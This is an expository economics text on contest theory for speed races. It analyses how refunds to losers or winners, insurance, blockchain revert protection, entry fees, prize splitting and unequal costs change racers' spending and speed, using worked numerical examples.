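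In general, a racer that commits x and wins with probability p expects p·V − x + (1 − p)·ρ·x. If one more dollar raises its chance of winning by p′, it stops adding money when

p′·(V − ρ·x) = 1 − ρ·(1 − p).

The refund lowers the reward on the left by the fraction ρ·x/V and the cost on the right by the fraction ρ·(1 − p). Adding a small refund to a race without one therefore raises commitments if x is less than (1 − p)·V. For two equal racers, the condition is that x is less than half the prize, which is true whenever they expect a profit.

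### The ratio contest

In a ratio contest, p′ equals R·p·(1 − p)/x. With n equal racers, p is 1/n, and the condition becomes

R·(n − 1)·(V − ρ·x) = x·(n² − ρ·n·(n − 1)).

Solving for x gives

gross outlay per racer = R·(n − 1)·V / [n² − ρ·(n − 1)·(n − R)].

For two racers with R = 1, this is V/(4 − ρ), a formula that also appears in the work of Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests*. For a prize of 100 dollars, it gives:

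| Share refunded to the loser | Each firm commits | Total committed | Total after refunds | Each firm expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| 50% | 28.57 | 57.14 | 42.86 | 28.57 |
| 100% | 33.33 | 66.67 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

The firms commit more money as the refund grows but pay less in the end. To see why, rewrite the condition as

x·(1 − ρ·(1 − p)) = R·p·(1 − p)·(V − ρ·x).

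The left side is what a racer pays on average after refunds. The right side is what the racer would spend on a prize of V − ρ·x if there were no refunds. The price of speed doesn't affect spending in a ratio contest, so only the smaller reward for winning matters, and net spending falls for any number of racers.

Refunds have a much larger effect in a crowded race. One of ten equal racers loses 90 percent of the time, so with a full refund (R = 1), each gets an extra dollar back 90 percent of the time. Each racer then commits 47 dollars instead of 9, and together they commit 474 dollars, about 4.7 times the prize. Nine of them get their money back, so the group pays only the winner's 47 dollars, compared with 90 without refunds. As more racers enter, each one's commitment approaches half the prize, and the total grows without limit.

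Refunds also make it easier for racers to settle on a fixed amount. For two equal racers, the highest R at which they can do so rises from 2 without refunds to (2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ) with a partial refund, or 3 if losers get half their money back. With a full refund there is no limit. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Andrew Yates that contests in which only the winner pays have exactly one pure equilibrium under weak assumptions. At R = 3 with a full refund, each firm commits 60 dollars, but only the winner pays, so the total paid is 60 dollars. Without refunds, the firms randomize and together pay 100 dollars on average.

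### Salvage value or somebody else's money

Whether refunds reduce waste depends on where the money comes from. If a losing laboratory sells its equipment to someone who can use it, the refund is a salvage value, and society loses only the laboratory's spending minus the refund. If a government or sponsor pays the refund, the labor and materials have still been used up, so society loses the full amount spent.

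In the example with two firms and a half refund, salvage reduces the waste from 50 dollars to 42.86, while a refund from a third-party sponsor raises it to 57.14. With ten racers and a full refund, the waste is 47 dollars with salvage and 474 with a sponsor, who pays 426 dollars in refunds for a race worth 100. If the outlays are fees to a blockchain's operator, most of the money is transferred rather than wasted in either case.

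*All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (Kang and Unwin, 2020) gives technologies that can be repurposed as an example of salvage value. Salvage value works like a refund to losers only if the winner can't recover the same money. A losing laboratory can reassign its equipment, while the winner still needs its own to make the product. But a trading firm can usually resell a server whether it wins or loses, so resale makes speed cheaper either way. In a ratio contest, racers then commit more, and their spending net of resale stays the same.

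Chowdhury and colleagues also report a result by Kovenock and Lu on suppliers who pay for quality before they know who will get a contract. Reimbursing the losers' quality costs raises quality and the suppliers' profits, but it lowers the buyer's payoff and total surplus. Each supplier ignores the part of the cost that somebody else will cover.

### Refunding the winner

A refund can also go to the winner, which makes speed cheaper and winning more valuable. Both effects push racers to commit more. Chowdhury and colleagues compare six schemes for a two-player ratio contest with R = 1, which differ in who gets the refund and who pays for it. In a war, for example, the loser may have to pay an indemnity that covers part of the victor's costs. The table applies their formulas to our two firms, with a refund of half the outlay.

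| Who gets the refund | Who pays it | Each firm commits | Total after refunds | Each firm expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| Loser | Third party | 28.57 | 42.86 | 28.57 |
| Winner | Third party | 40.00 | 60.00 | 20.00 |
| Both | Third party | 50.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| Loser | Winner | 25.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| Winner | Loser | 50.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| Both | Each other | 50.00 | 100.00 | 0 |

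If each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the money it commits, a refund that the winner pays to the loser doesn't change either firm's incentives. Suppose one firm commits 30 dollars, the other commits 20, and the loser gets half its money back. The first firm wins 60 percent of the time and then pays 10 dollars, for an average of 6. It loses 40 percent of the time and then receives 15 dollars, which is also 6 on average. The two averages cancel whatever amounts the firms commit.

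If the loser has to cover half of the winner's spending, each dollar a firm commits costs it, on average, only 50 cents and costs its rival the other 50. Each firm therefore commits twice as much as before, and their spending uses up the whole prize, so neither makes a profit. If the loser had to cover more than half, the firms would expect to lose money and would rather stay out.

Matros and Armanios (2009), in *Tullock's contest with reimbursements*, found that refunding the winner maximizes the racers' net total spending and refunding the losers minimizes it. The size of the difference follows from the condition for the best outlay. A refund scheme expected to cost its sponsor one cent for every dollar committed encourages spending as much as a price cut of 1 + R·(n − 1)/n cents per dollar if the money goes to the winner, but only 1 − R/n cents if it goes to the losers. For two racers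 with R = 1, these are 1.5 and 0.5 cents.

The same difference matters when contests compete for participants. *Competing Contests with Reimbursement* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2010) models researchers who divide a fixed amount of effort between two contests with different prizes. Each organizer wants as much effort as possible after paying refunds. In equilibrium, neither organizer refunds losers unless it refunds its winner in full, because moving money from the losers to the winner attracts the same effort for less money. The contest with the smaller prize refunds at least as large a share as the other. Because total effort is fixed, refunds only move it from one contest to the other, and both organizers may be worse off than if neither had offered any.

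If the winner gets a full refund, each firm commits 100 dollars in equilibrium and expects no profit, but it would do equally well with any other amount as long as its rival commits 100. If it committed 50 dollars, for example, it would win 100 dollars a third of the time and lose 50 dollars two thirds of the time, which averages zero. This prediction seems fragile because the firm has no reason to choose 100 dollars except that its rival's choice depends on it. *Sad-Loser contests*, a 2012 paper by Matros, proves that this indifference holds in every equilibrium where at least two racers take part.

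It also proves that a racer with a higher valuation then spends less than one with a lower valuation and wins less often. If winning is worth 100 dollars to one firm and 50 to the other, the first commits 50 and the second 100, because each has to commit its rival's valuation to make the rival indifferent. An organizer who wants the stronger contestant to win should therefore avoid this scheme.

### When a refund helps the weaker racer

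Refunding losers narrows the gap in the racers' chances of winning, but the stronger racer stays ahead. Chowdhury and colleagues simulate a race in which winning is worth 100 dollars to one firm and 10 to the other. Without refunds, the firms commit 8.26 and 0.83 dollars. With a full refund, they commit 17.07 and 4.43, and the weaker firm's chance of winning rises from 9 to 21 percent. The weaker firm usually loses and gets its money back, so the refund makes speed much cheaper for it than for its rival. The stronger firm then has to commit more to stay well ahead.

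In this case net spending rises too, from 9.09 dollars to 14.47, so an organizer who collects the outlays and pays the refunds earns more with a full refund than with none. When the firms are equal, the organizer earns less with a full refund. Chowdhury and colleagues write that the refund raises the organizer's earnings only when one firm values winning more than 23.4 times as much as the other. But in their simulations it already does so at valuations of 100 and 20, a ratio of 5. The number 23.4 appears to be the weaker firm's valuation when the stronger firm's is 100, so the correct ratio is about 4.3.

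### Selling insurance to racers

An organizer can also sell refunds. In *Contests with insurance* (Minchuk and Sela, 2020), contestants in an all-pay auction can pay a premium to get the cost of their effort back if they lose. Minchuk and Sela show that selling this insurance can be profitable for an organizer who counts effort and premiums as income and reimbursements as a cost.

The two-firm ratio contest with R = 1 shows why. Suppose each firm chooses its insurance and speed together, without seeing the other's choices. If both buy full insurance, each commits 33.33 dollars and expects to gain 33.33 before paying the premium. If one firm went uninsured while its rival's choices stayed the same, it would do best to commit 24.40 dollars and would expect to gain 17.86. Each firm is therefore willing to pay a premium of up to the difference, 15.47 dollars.

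At that premium, the organizer collects 64.27 dollars after refunds, compared with 50 without insurance. Each firm expects to gain 17.86 dollars instead of 25. Insurance encourages each firm to commit more, which hurts its rival. But a firm can't undo its rival's decision to insure, so it buys insurance too. Both firms would gain from a binding promise not to insure.

### Refunds when delays are random

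In an additive-noise contest with two equal racers, the condition for the best speed is

f(0)·(V − ρ·C(s)) = C′(s)·(1 − ρ/2).

Without a refund, C′(s) equals f(0)·V. If C(s) is less than V/2 at that speed, introducing a refund makes the gain from extra speed larger than its cost, so both racers go faster until the gain and cost are equal again. A refund therefore raises speed exactly when racers keep some surplus without it.

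This result covers every β above 1 for which the no-refund equilibrium exists, since racers would not take part if they had to spend more than V/2. Mamageishvili and Schlegel prove it only for β of at least 2. In their proof, they also set f(0), V and c equal to 1 "without loss of generality", but choosing units of speed and money can fix only two of the three.

Consider the earlier example with β = 2, c = 1, f(0) = 0.4 and V = 5:

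| Share refunded to the loser | Speed | Each trader commits | Average net outlay per trader | Each trader expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 0.86 | 1.64 |

A full refund raises each trader's commitment by 72 percent. In the ratio contest, net spending falls steadily as the refund grows, but here a small refund raises it slightly. With a smaller prize, even a full refund raises net spending. At V = 2.5, each trader's average net spending rises from 0.25 to 0.29 with a full refund, which leaves both traders worse off.

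The reason is that spending in this model depends on the price of speed. With quadratic costs, halving that price doubles both speed and the money spent on it. If the prize is small, a racer spends only a tiny fraction of it, so the refund a winner gives up hardly matters and the lower price has the larger effect. In this example, a full refund reduces net spending only if the prize is above about 3.7.

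Refunds also let traders choose a fixed speed when the prize is large. Without them, two traders competing for a prize of 20 have to randomize. With a full refund, a trader that matches its rival expects (V − C)/2, so it profits as long as its outlay C is less than the prize V. If the delays follow a bell curve, it is then an equilibrium for both traders to choose the same fixed speed, whatever the prize. At V = 20, each commits 11.5 and expects to gain 4.2, compared with 1.1 without refunds.

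Mamageishvili and Schlegel also derive the condition for traders who have to win two separate races and get a refund in each race they lose:

f(0)·(V − 2·ρ·C(s)) = C′(s)·(2 − ρ).

They compare this with a single race only numerically. In the example with V = 5, a full refund raises each trader's total commitment in two races from 0.50 to 1.17, which is still less than the 1.72 in a single race.

### Refunds when the fastest always wins

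In an all-pay auction, a racer that commits C and beats all its rivals with probability q expects

q·(V − C) − (1 − q)·(1 − ρ)·C.

As long as the refund is incomplete, equal racers expect no profit in the symmetric equilibrium, just as without refunds. Setting the expression equal to zero gives the chance that all rivals commit at most C:

q = (1 − ρ)·C / (V − ρ·C).

The probability that one particular racer commits at most C is q^(1/(n−1)). For two racers and a prize of 100 dollars, the results are:

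| Share refunded to the loser | Average commitment per firm | Total committed | Total after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 61 | 123 | 100 |
| 90% | 83 | 165 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Small commitments become rarer because firms can risk more when they expect some of their money back. Net spending stays at 100 dollars because expected profits are still zero. If a third party pays the refunds, the resources used up rise from 100 dollars to 200. The extra resources make the winner somewhat faster. With β = 2 and c = 1, the expected winning speed rises from 8 without a refund to 8.7 with a half refund and 10 with a full one.

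With a full refund, only the winner pays, as in an ordinary auction. Both firms commit 100 dollars. The winner breaks even, and the loser gets everything back. With more than two racers, at least two have to commit the full 100 dollars, and the others can commit any amount up to that.

When two racers compete and the loser gets a partial refund, the mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium. *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2024) proves this for a large class of contests in which the players' own efforts can change the value of the prize. A partial loser refund fits that model if the prize is treated as V − ρ·C and the sunk cost as (1 − ρ)·C. Forecasts therefore don't need to allow for a refund moving the two racers to an entirely different pattern of behavior.

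Refunding the winner also leaves net spending at 100 dollars, but it spreads commitments over a wider range. If a third party returns half of the winner's outlay, a firm can commit up to 200 dollars and still break even if it wins. Each of the two firms then commits 77 dollars on average.

### Racers with private information

Kang and Unwin study refunds in all-pay auctions where each bidder has private information about the prize. Suppose two firms each know only their own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. A firm that values the prize at $50 bids $12.50 without refunds, $16.67 if losers get half their bid back, and $25 if they get all of it back. Its average payment is $12.50 in all three cases, because the higher bid offsets the refund.

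Refunds do matter when the firms' information is correlated, for example because both have studied the same market. A firm with very favorable information then expects its rival's information to be favorable too. If it bids low anyway, it loses more often than a less optimistic firm would with the same bid, and so collects more refunds. This makes low bids more attractive, and the seller earns less. Kang and Unwin prove that a partial refund never increases the seller's revenue. They conclude that it always reduces revenue, but with independent valuations, as in the example, revenue stays the same.

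Kang and Unwin also consider an entrance fee that everybody pays and only the winner gets back. This is like adding the fee to the prize, so bids rise. They conclude that the seller always prefers a higher fee, but they assume that every bidder enters. A bidder with a very low valuation almost never wins, so on average it would lose nearly the whole fee and be better off not entering. If entry is voluntary, a high fee may therefore leave the seller with few bidders or none.

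In *Effect of reimbursement on all-pay auction*, Minchuk (2018) finds that refunding the winner raises expected revenue when effort costs are concave (each extra unit of effort adds less cost than the last) and lowers it when they are convex. Most models of speed races assume convex costs, so this result is a reason not to refund the winner if the organizer wants more speed after subtracting the cost of the refunds.

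### Minimum fees and failed transactions

Traders on a blockchain usually pay a minimum fee for each transaction and can add a bid to have it processed earlier. A transaction that arrives too late typically fails, or "reverts", but the sender still pays part of the fee. On automated exchanges, a failed transaction often uses only 10 to 20 percent of the computation of a successful one, so the sender pays correspondingly less. Some operators offer revert protection, which means they exclude failed transactions and the sender pays nothing. In *Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024) ask why operators would give up these fees.

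In their model, n traders compete for an opportunity worth V, the minimum fee is g and the highest bid wins. Let k be the part of the minimum fee that a loser does not get back. A trader that bids nothing above the minimum wins only if everyone else stays out. If each trader stays out with probability a, this happens with probability a^(n−1). The trader then gains V − g, and otherwise it loses k. It is indifferent between entering and staying out when

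a^(n−1)·(V − g) = (1 − a^(n−1))·k,

which gives

a = (k/(V − g + k))^(1/(n−1)).

Because traders expect no profit, their payments equal V on average whenever somebody enters. Nobody enters with probability a^n, so expected revenue is

V·(1 − a^n).

Without refunds, k equals g, and the result is Hillman and Samet's solution for a race with a minimum outlay. The next table shows the effect of refunding the minimum fee when ten traders compete for 100 dollars and the fee is 20.

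| Share of minimum fee refunded | Chance that a trader stays out | Average number of transactions sent | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 1.6 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 78% | 2.2 | 91.3 |
| 90% | 66% | 3.4 | 98.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Refunding the minimum fee raises revenue because traders are more willing to enter, so an opportunity is less likely to go untaken. It also helps keep prices accurate, since an untaken opportunity leaves the price gap open.

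Refunding what losers bid above the minimum has no effect on revenue. A trader that is only just willing to enter will bid the minimum, so the refund is worth nothing to it and doesn't change how often traders stay out. Those that do enter bid more, until they again expect no profit, and their higher bids offset the refunds.

Who receives the fees also matters. Ethereum destroys the minimum fee, so the company that assembles the transactions into a block earns only the additional bids. In the example, a full refund raises this income from about 50 dollars to 80. Zhu and colleagues' formulas for a very large number of traders separate the revenue from minimum fees and additional bids, but the signs of the terms that divide revenue between the two are swapped. As a result, the printed formulas can give negative revenue from minimum fees.

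### The cost of spam

If losing costs nothing, traders have no financial reason to hold back transactions that are almost certain to fail. Failed transactions are already common. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) reports a failure rate of 11 percent in one sample from the blockchain Base. Full protection keeps failed transactions out of the blocks, but the operator still has to run part of each transaction to find out whether it will fail.

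Suppose this costs the operator c dollars per transaction. One more entrant adds V to revenue if nobody else enters, which happens with probability a^(n−1). The operator should therefore encourage entry until a^(n−1)·V equals c. Combining this with the traders' indifference condition gives the best value of k:

k = c·(V − g)/(V − c),

provided that c is no more than g. If c is larger, the operator should not refund the minimum fee at all.

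In the example with ten traders and a checking cost of one dollar, the operator earns the most by refunding losers 96 percent of the minimum fee. Keeping the other 4 percent is enough to prevent most of the spam, and traders send four transactions on average. The operator earns 95.4 dollars after costs, compared with 90 with a full refund and 81.6 with no refund.

The operator can also refund the minimum fee in full and charge every trader the one-dollar checking cost upfront. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this is more profitable when the cost is small, but they seem to count the charge as income without deducting the cost it covers. With that cost deducted, the operator earns $95.38 in the example, about two cents less than with the best partial refund.

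They also describe an equilibrium under the upfront charge in which at least two traders bid V − g − c, but this is not an equilibrium. A trader that ties for first place at that bid breaks even if it wins and loses c otherwise, so it would do better to stay out. The upfront charge works like an unrefunded part of the minimum fee, and traders have to randomize.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) similarly models spam as speculative transactions that traders send until the expected profit from each one is zero. In the model, processing transactions in order of their bids reduces spam if enough of the scarce space goes to high bidders early in the block. An operator may therefore be able to limit spam without making losers pay more.

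An auction can also charge some losers and not others. In the design described in *Using "Failure Costs" to Guarantee Execution Quality* (2025), a bidder whose transaction fails when its turn comes pays part of the difference between its bid and the lower bid that succeeds, plus the cost of the computation it used. The charge therefore falls on bidders who promise more than they can deliver. A bidder that is only outbid pays nothing, so honest bidders don't risk a charge by bidding slightly too low.

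### Paying bidders to stay in an auction

A seller can also choose when to refund bidders. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (Nelson, Stanick and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the price rises in steps and bidders must confirm at each step that they want to continue. On a blockchain, every confirmation costs a network fee. The fee may drive bidders out early, so the seller can promise in advance to reimburse it in certain rounds. The seller then reimburses everyone who continues in those rounds, including the eventual winner.

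In the main example, two bidders each have a private signal of 0 or 1, and the object is worth the sum of the signals. The price rises from 0 to 2 in steps of one half. Bidders with a signal of 0 leave immediately. If both signals are 1 and confirmations are free, both bidders stay until the price reaches 2.

If the fee is small enough, the seller earns the most by reimbursing only the last decision, in full. The promise of this payment gives both bidders a reason to continue in the second round at their own expense. Some auctions then end in the third round, before the seller has to pay anything. In a numerical example, receipts from the sale are 18 percent lower than under the cheapest reimbursements that keep both bidders in until the end. But the seller saves so much on reimbursements that its net revenue is 8 percent higher.

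The best timing for reimbursements depends on the auction. Nelson and colleagues also tested 625 schedules with computer-trained bidders in a four-bidder auction that had higher fees and larger price steps. Reimbursing half of the fee in the second round and a quarter in the third earned about 4 percent more than reimbursing only the last decision or nothing.

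## What changes with more racers, or with unequal ones?

If more firms join the two racing for our 100 dollars, each firm has a smaller chance of winning and spends less on average, in both the ratio contest and the all-pay auction. The table shows the results at β = 2 when all firms have the same costs and behave alike. The ratio contest results use r = 1, so R is one half.

| Racers | Ratio contest: each spends | Ratio contest: total | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: total | All-pay auction: expected winning speed (top speed = 1) |
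|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.50 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 11.11 | 33 | 33 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 45 | 10 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Very many | Almost 0 | 50 | Almost 0 | 100 | 0.67 |

In the ratio contest, total spending is R·V·(n − 1)/n, which rises towards R·V as the number of racers, n, grows. The contest works like a raffle. Each new ticket makes every existing ticket less likely to win, including the buyer's own, so buying one helps somebody who holds a tenth of the tickets more than somebody who holds half. Firms in a crowded race therefore have more reason to spend, relative to their chance of winning.

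Each firm works more slowly in a larger field, but the first success can still come sooner. In a patent race with c = 1, each firm works at a rate of 3.5 when there are two firms and 2.1 when there are ten. The combined rate rises from 7.1 to 21.2, so the average wait for the invention falls by about two thirds.

In the all-pay auction, average total spending stays at V as more firms enter, but less of it comes from the winner. The winner spends V·n/(2n − 1) on average, which for a 100-dollar prize is 67 dollars with two firms, 53 with ten and close to 50 with very many. The expected winning speed, (V/c)^(1/β)·nβ/(nβ + n − 1), also falls as n grows, approaching β/(β + 1) of the top speed. At β = 4, it falls only from 0.89 of the top speed with two firms to 0.80 with very many, because a firm that spends less gives up little speed when costs are steep.

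### More racers when delays are random

In an additive-noise contest, a third racer may not change anyone's speed. With two rivals instead of one, a firm is twice as likely to be nearly tied with one of them, which is when a little extra speed matters. But overtaking that rival wins the race only if the firm is also ahead of the other one. If the random terms are symmetric around their average, the firm is ahead of the other rival half the time, so the two effects cancel.

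When delays follow a bell curve and there are more than three racers, each racer slows down. The next table extends the earlier example with β = 2, c = 1, V = 5 and f(0) = 0.4 for any pair of traders.

| Traders | Speed of each | Total speed | Total spending | Rent dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 60% |

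Total spending falls between five and ten traders even though total speed rises, because slow connections are much cheaper per unit of speed.

The effect of adding racers also depends on the kind of luck. Drugov and Ryvkin, in *Winner-Take-All Tournaments*, show that the effect of n on each racer's effort follows the shape of the noise density. The effect on total effort follows the hazard rate, which is the chance that a random term goes no higher once it has reached a given level. Ryvkin and Drugov find that total effort can fall as racers join if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme luck is fairly common. The winner is then usually someone very lucky, so a little extra speed seldom decides the race. For example, suppose the chance that a racer's random term exceeds x is 1/x for any x above 1. With quadratic costs and a small enough prize, adding a third racer reduces total speed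 by a quarter.

### When entry costs money

So far the number of racers has been fixed. In Cornes and Hartley's model, potential racers decide one after another whether to pay an entry fee, and those who pay compete in a ratio contest. Racers keep entering until the next one would not earn back the fee.

With R = 1 and a prize of 100 dollars, each of n firms expects a profit of 100/n² dollars before the entry fee. If the fee is 5 dollars, four firms enter and expect 6.25 dollars each before paying it. A fifth firm would lower that to 4 dollars, less than the fee, so it stays out. The four firms spend 75 dollars on speed and 20 on fees, which together use up 95 percent of the prize.

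Cornes and Hartley turn this into a lower bound on dissipation. If only four firms compete, the fee must be high enough to keep out a fifth, so at R = 1 spending on speed and fees together use up at least 91 percent of the prize. At R = 0.5, four firms spend just 37.5 percent of the prize on speed, but fees raise the total to at least 85.5 percent. The bound is lower with fewer firms. If the fee is slightly above 11 dollars at R = 1, two firms enter and use up 72 percent of the prize, including fees.

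A low fee attracts more firms, so it doesn't keep the total low. At R = 0.5 and a fee of one dollar, 50 firms enter and spend 49 dollars on speed and 50 on fees. As the fee approaches zero, total spending on speed and fees approaches the full prize for any R up to 1. A high β therefore saves much less in a race that anyone can join, because new entrants' fees use up what the racers save on speed.

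In an all-pay auction, where the fastest always wins, the same sequence of decisions has the opposite result. Two identical firms expect no profit from racing, so a second firm that sees the first has entered would lose its fee by joining. The first firm then wins the 100 dollars for the fee and a token effort. But if firms can't see who has entered, they randomize as in Hillman and Samet's solution for a minimum outlay, and with a modest fee they use up nearly the whole prize.

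### Splitting the prize

An organizer with 100 dollars to award could also reward the runner-up. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, study identical contestants whose results depend only on effort, as in an all-pay auction. They find that more unequal prizes lower expected effort when costs are convex and raise it when costs are concave. So under convex costs, a single prize produces the least expected effort of any division that gives nothing to the slowest racer.

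Identical contestants expect no profit however the organizer divides the prize money, so each always spends V/n on average. Compared with several smaller prizes, a single large prize rewards middling speeds less and top speeds more, so contestants spread their speeds out. With convex costs, widely spread speeds cost more than moderate speeds with the same average, so average speed has to fall to keep average spending at V/n. With concave costs, spreading out is cheaper and average speed rises, and with linear costs it stays the same.

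Three equal teams with β = 2 and c = 1 have an average speed of 5.0 if the fastest gets 100 dollars, and 5.55 if the two fastest get 50 each. But the fastest of the three reaches 7.5 on average with the single prize and 6.7 with two prizes. An organizer who needs one very fast vehicle is therefore better off offering a single prize.

Fang and colleagues also find that adding contestants, or scaling up the contest, discourages effort under convex costs. Suppose two races, each with two teams and a prize of 100 dollars, merge into one four-team race that pays 100 dollars to each of the two fastest. At β = 2, average speed falls from 6.7 to 6.4, although each team still spends 50 dollars on average.

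### When racers choose their own risk

Teams can often choose how risky to be as well as how hard to work. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which a railway company held to find the best locomotive. One entry was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable, while others used new designs that could do very well or break down. In their model, each contestant chooses an effort and can add any gamble to the result, as long as the gamble doesn't change the average result and can't push the result below zero.

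Suppose a team wants an equal chance of a speed of 4 or 8, and speed s costs s² dollars. If it varies its effort, it pays $16 or $64, an average of $40. It can instead pay $36 for the effort needed to reach a speed of 6 and choose a risky design that is equally likely to turn out 2 faster or 2 slower. With convex costs, teams therefore choose one fixed effort and use the design to vary their speed. Unequal prizes still encourage them to spread out their results, but doing so no longer raises the cost of effort.

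The equilibrium effort follows from what a unit of speed is worth. A team's expected winnings must rise in proportion to its speed, up to the highest speed anyone reaches, since teams would otherwise gamble differently. A team with effort x wins V/n on average, so one more unit of effort is worth V/(n·x), and the team stops when

x·C′(x) = V/n.

This condition does not depend on how the prize is divided. If C(x) = c·x^β, each team spends V/(n·β), and total spending is V/β. The table shows these amounts for the three teams.

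| | Average speed | Fastest team's expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed designs, one prize | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Fixed designs, two prizes | 5.55 | 6.68 |
| Risky designs allowed, one prize | 4.08 | 7.35 |
| Risky designs allowed, two prizes | 4.08 | 5.51 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single prize maximizes expected effort whether costs are concave, convex, or switch from one to the other. Under convex costs, other ways of dividing the prize money yield the same expected effort, but a single prize produces a faster winner. Under concave costs, no racer wants to gamble through the design because varying effort costs less, so a single prize is best for the same reason as in Fang and colleagues' model.

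When teams can gamble, they also keep some of the prize. At β = 2, they spend half its value instead of all of it. This model suits builders of experimental vehicles better than firms that order a cable, because a cable's speed is fairly predictable.

### A stronger racer in a ratio contest

Real racers rarely have the same costs or value the prize equally. In a ratio contest between two firms, the condition for the best outlay is the same as before except that each firm has its own value of winning:

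x₁ = R·p·(1 − p)·V₁ and x₂ = R·p·(1 − p)·V₂.

The firms' spending is therefore in the ratio V₁/V₂. If speed costs them c₁·s^β and c₂·s^β, the money buys speeds in the ratio ((V₁/c₁)/(V₂/c₂))^(1/β). Raising this to the power r gives the odds that the first firm wins:

odds = ((V₁/c₁)/(V₂/c₂))^R.

A higher β lowers R, which narrows a given advantage. The table shows results for two firms that each value the prize at $100, where the second firm's costs are twice the first's. Total spending with equal costs is in brackets.

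| β | Ratio contest (r = 1): stronger firm wins | Ratio contest: total spending | All-pay auction: stronger firm wins | All-pay auction: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 44.4 (50) | 75% | 50 (100) |
| 2 | 59% | 24.3 (25) | 75% | 50 (100) |
| 4 | 54% | 12.4 (12.5) | 75% | 50 (100) |

### What the stronger racer keeps when the fastest always wins

In the all-pay auction, β makes no difference to who wins or how much the firms spend. Siegel found a formula for the racers' expected profits that explains why and doesn't require solving for their strategies. A racer's reach is the highest speed at which it would break even if it were certain to win. Let T be the second-highest reach. If there is one prize, the racer with the highest reach expects a profit of

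V₁ − C₁(T),

and everyone else expects zero.

No racer goes faster than its reach, because at that speed it would lose money even if it won. The strongest racer can therefore guarantee a win by going slightly faster than T, so its expected profit is at least V₁ − C₁(T).

The earlier argument about the slowest speed in use applies to any two racers, so at least one of each pair expects no profit. That means at most one racer can expect a profit, and it must be the strongest.

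The strongest racer must also sometimes choose a speed near or above T. Otherwise the second-strongest could make a profit by winning for certain at a speed below its own reach. A racer earns the same on average at every speed it uses, so the strongest can't earn more than it would by winning for certain at T. The proof requires that only one racer has a reach of exactly T and that this racer's costs are still rising at that speed.

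If speed s costs the first firm c₁·s^β and the second firm c₂·s^β, the second firm can go as fast as (V₂/c₂)^(1/β) before its costs exceed V₂, the prize's value to it. That speed would cost the first firm V₂·c₁/c₂, so the first firm's profit is V₁ − V₂·c₁/c₂. If both firms value the prize at 100 dollars and the second firm's costs are twice as high, the first firm's profit is 50 dollars for any β.

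The second firm stays out of half the races and otherwise spends between 0 and 100 dollars. The first spends between 0 and 50. Each spends 25 dollars on average. When one firm cuts its costs, the expected winning speed can fall. At β = 2, two firms that both pay 2·s² for speed s have an expected winning speed of 5.7. If one of them halves its costs, it keeps choosing the same speeds, because those speeds leave its rival indifferent between racing and staying out. The rival now stays out half the time, and the expected winning speed falls to 5.2.

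A firm that is weaker than the second-strongest at every speed never takes part. Siegel shows that a third firm must enter some of the time if it can reach low speeds very cheaply, for instance because of earlier investments, even if high speeds cost it more than they cost anyone else. If it always stayed out, low speeds would offer it an easy profit. When it does sometimes enter, it expects no profit, and total spending stays the same.

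Siegel points out that a larger prize can hurt the stronger racer because it also raises the weaker racer's reach. Suppose one firm pays s² dollars for speed s and the other pays 20s dollars. With a prize of 200 dollars, the second firm's reach is 200/20 = 10, and the first firm keeps 200 − 10² = 100 dollars. With a prize of 300 dollars, the second firm's reach rises to 15, and the first firm keeps only 300 − 15² = 75 dollars.

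A limit on speed can also hurt the stronger racer. Vartiainen discusses a finding by Che and Gale that a cap on bids can raise total spending. In the example with costs of s² and 2·s², suppose neither firm can exceed a speed of 4.9, however much it spends. Reaching that speed costs the firms 24 and 48 dollars. Both choose exactly 4.9, since neither can be outrun at that speed and a tie gives each an even chance of winning the 100 dollars. Total spending rises from 50 dollars to 72, and the stronger firm's profit falls from 50 to 26. If costs instead rise very steeply near the limit, but the stronger firm still pays half as much as the other for every speed, it keeps its profit of 50 dollars.

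### Does inequality lower total spending?

In these examples, the unequal firms spend less than two firms that both have the lower costs. In the ratio contest, spending affects the outcome less when the race is lopsided. In the all-pay auction, the weaker firm often stays out, and the stronger firm keeps some money as profit instead of spending it on the race.

The usual explanation is that the weaker player gives up and the stronger one can then relax. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that this story has no robust basis in theory for contests that take place in a single round. In a ratio contest with R = 1, total spending is V₁·V₂/(V₁ + V₂), or half the harmonic mean of the two values, and the effect of inequality depends on how it arises:

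| First firm's value | Second firm's value | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 150 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 66.7 |

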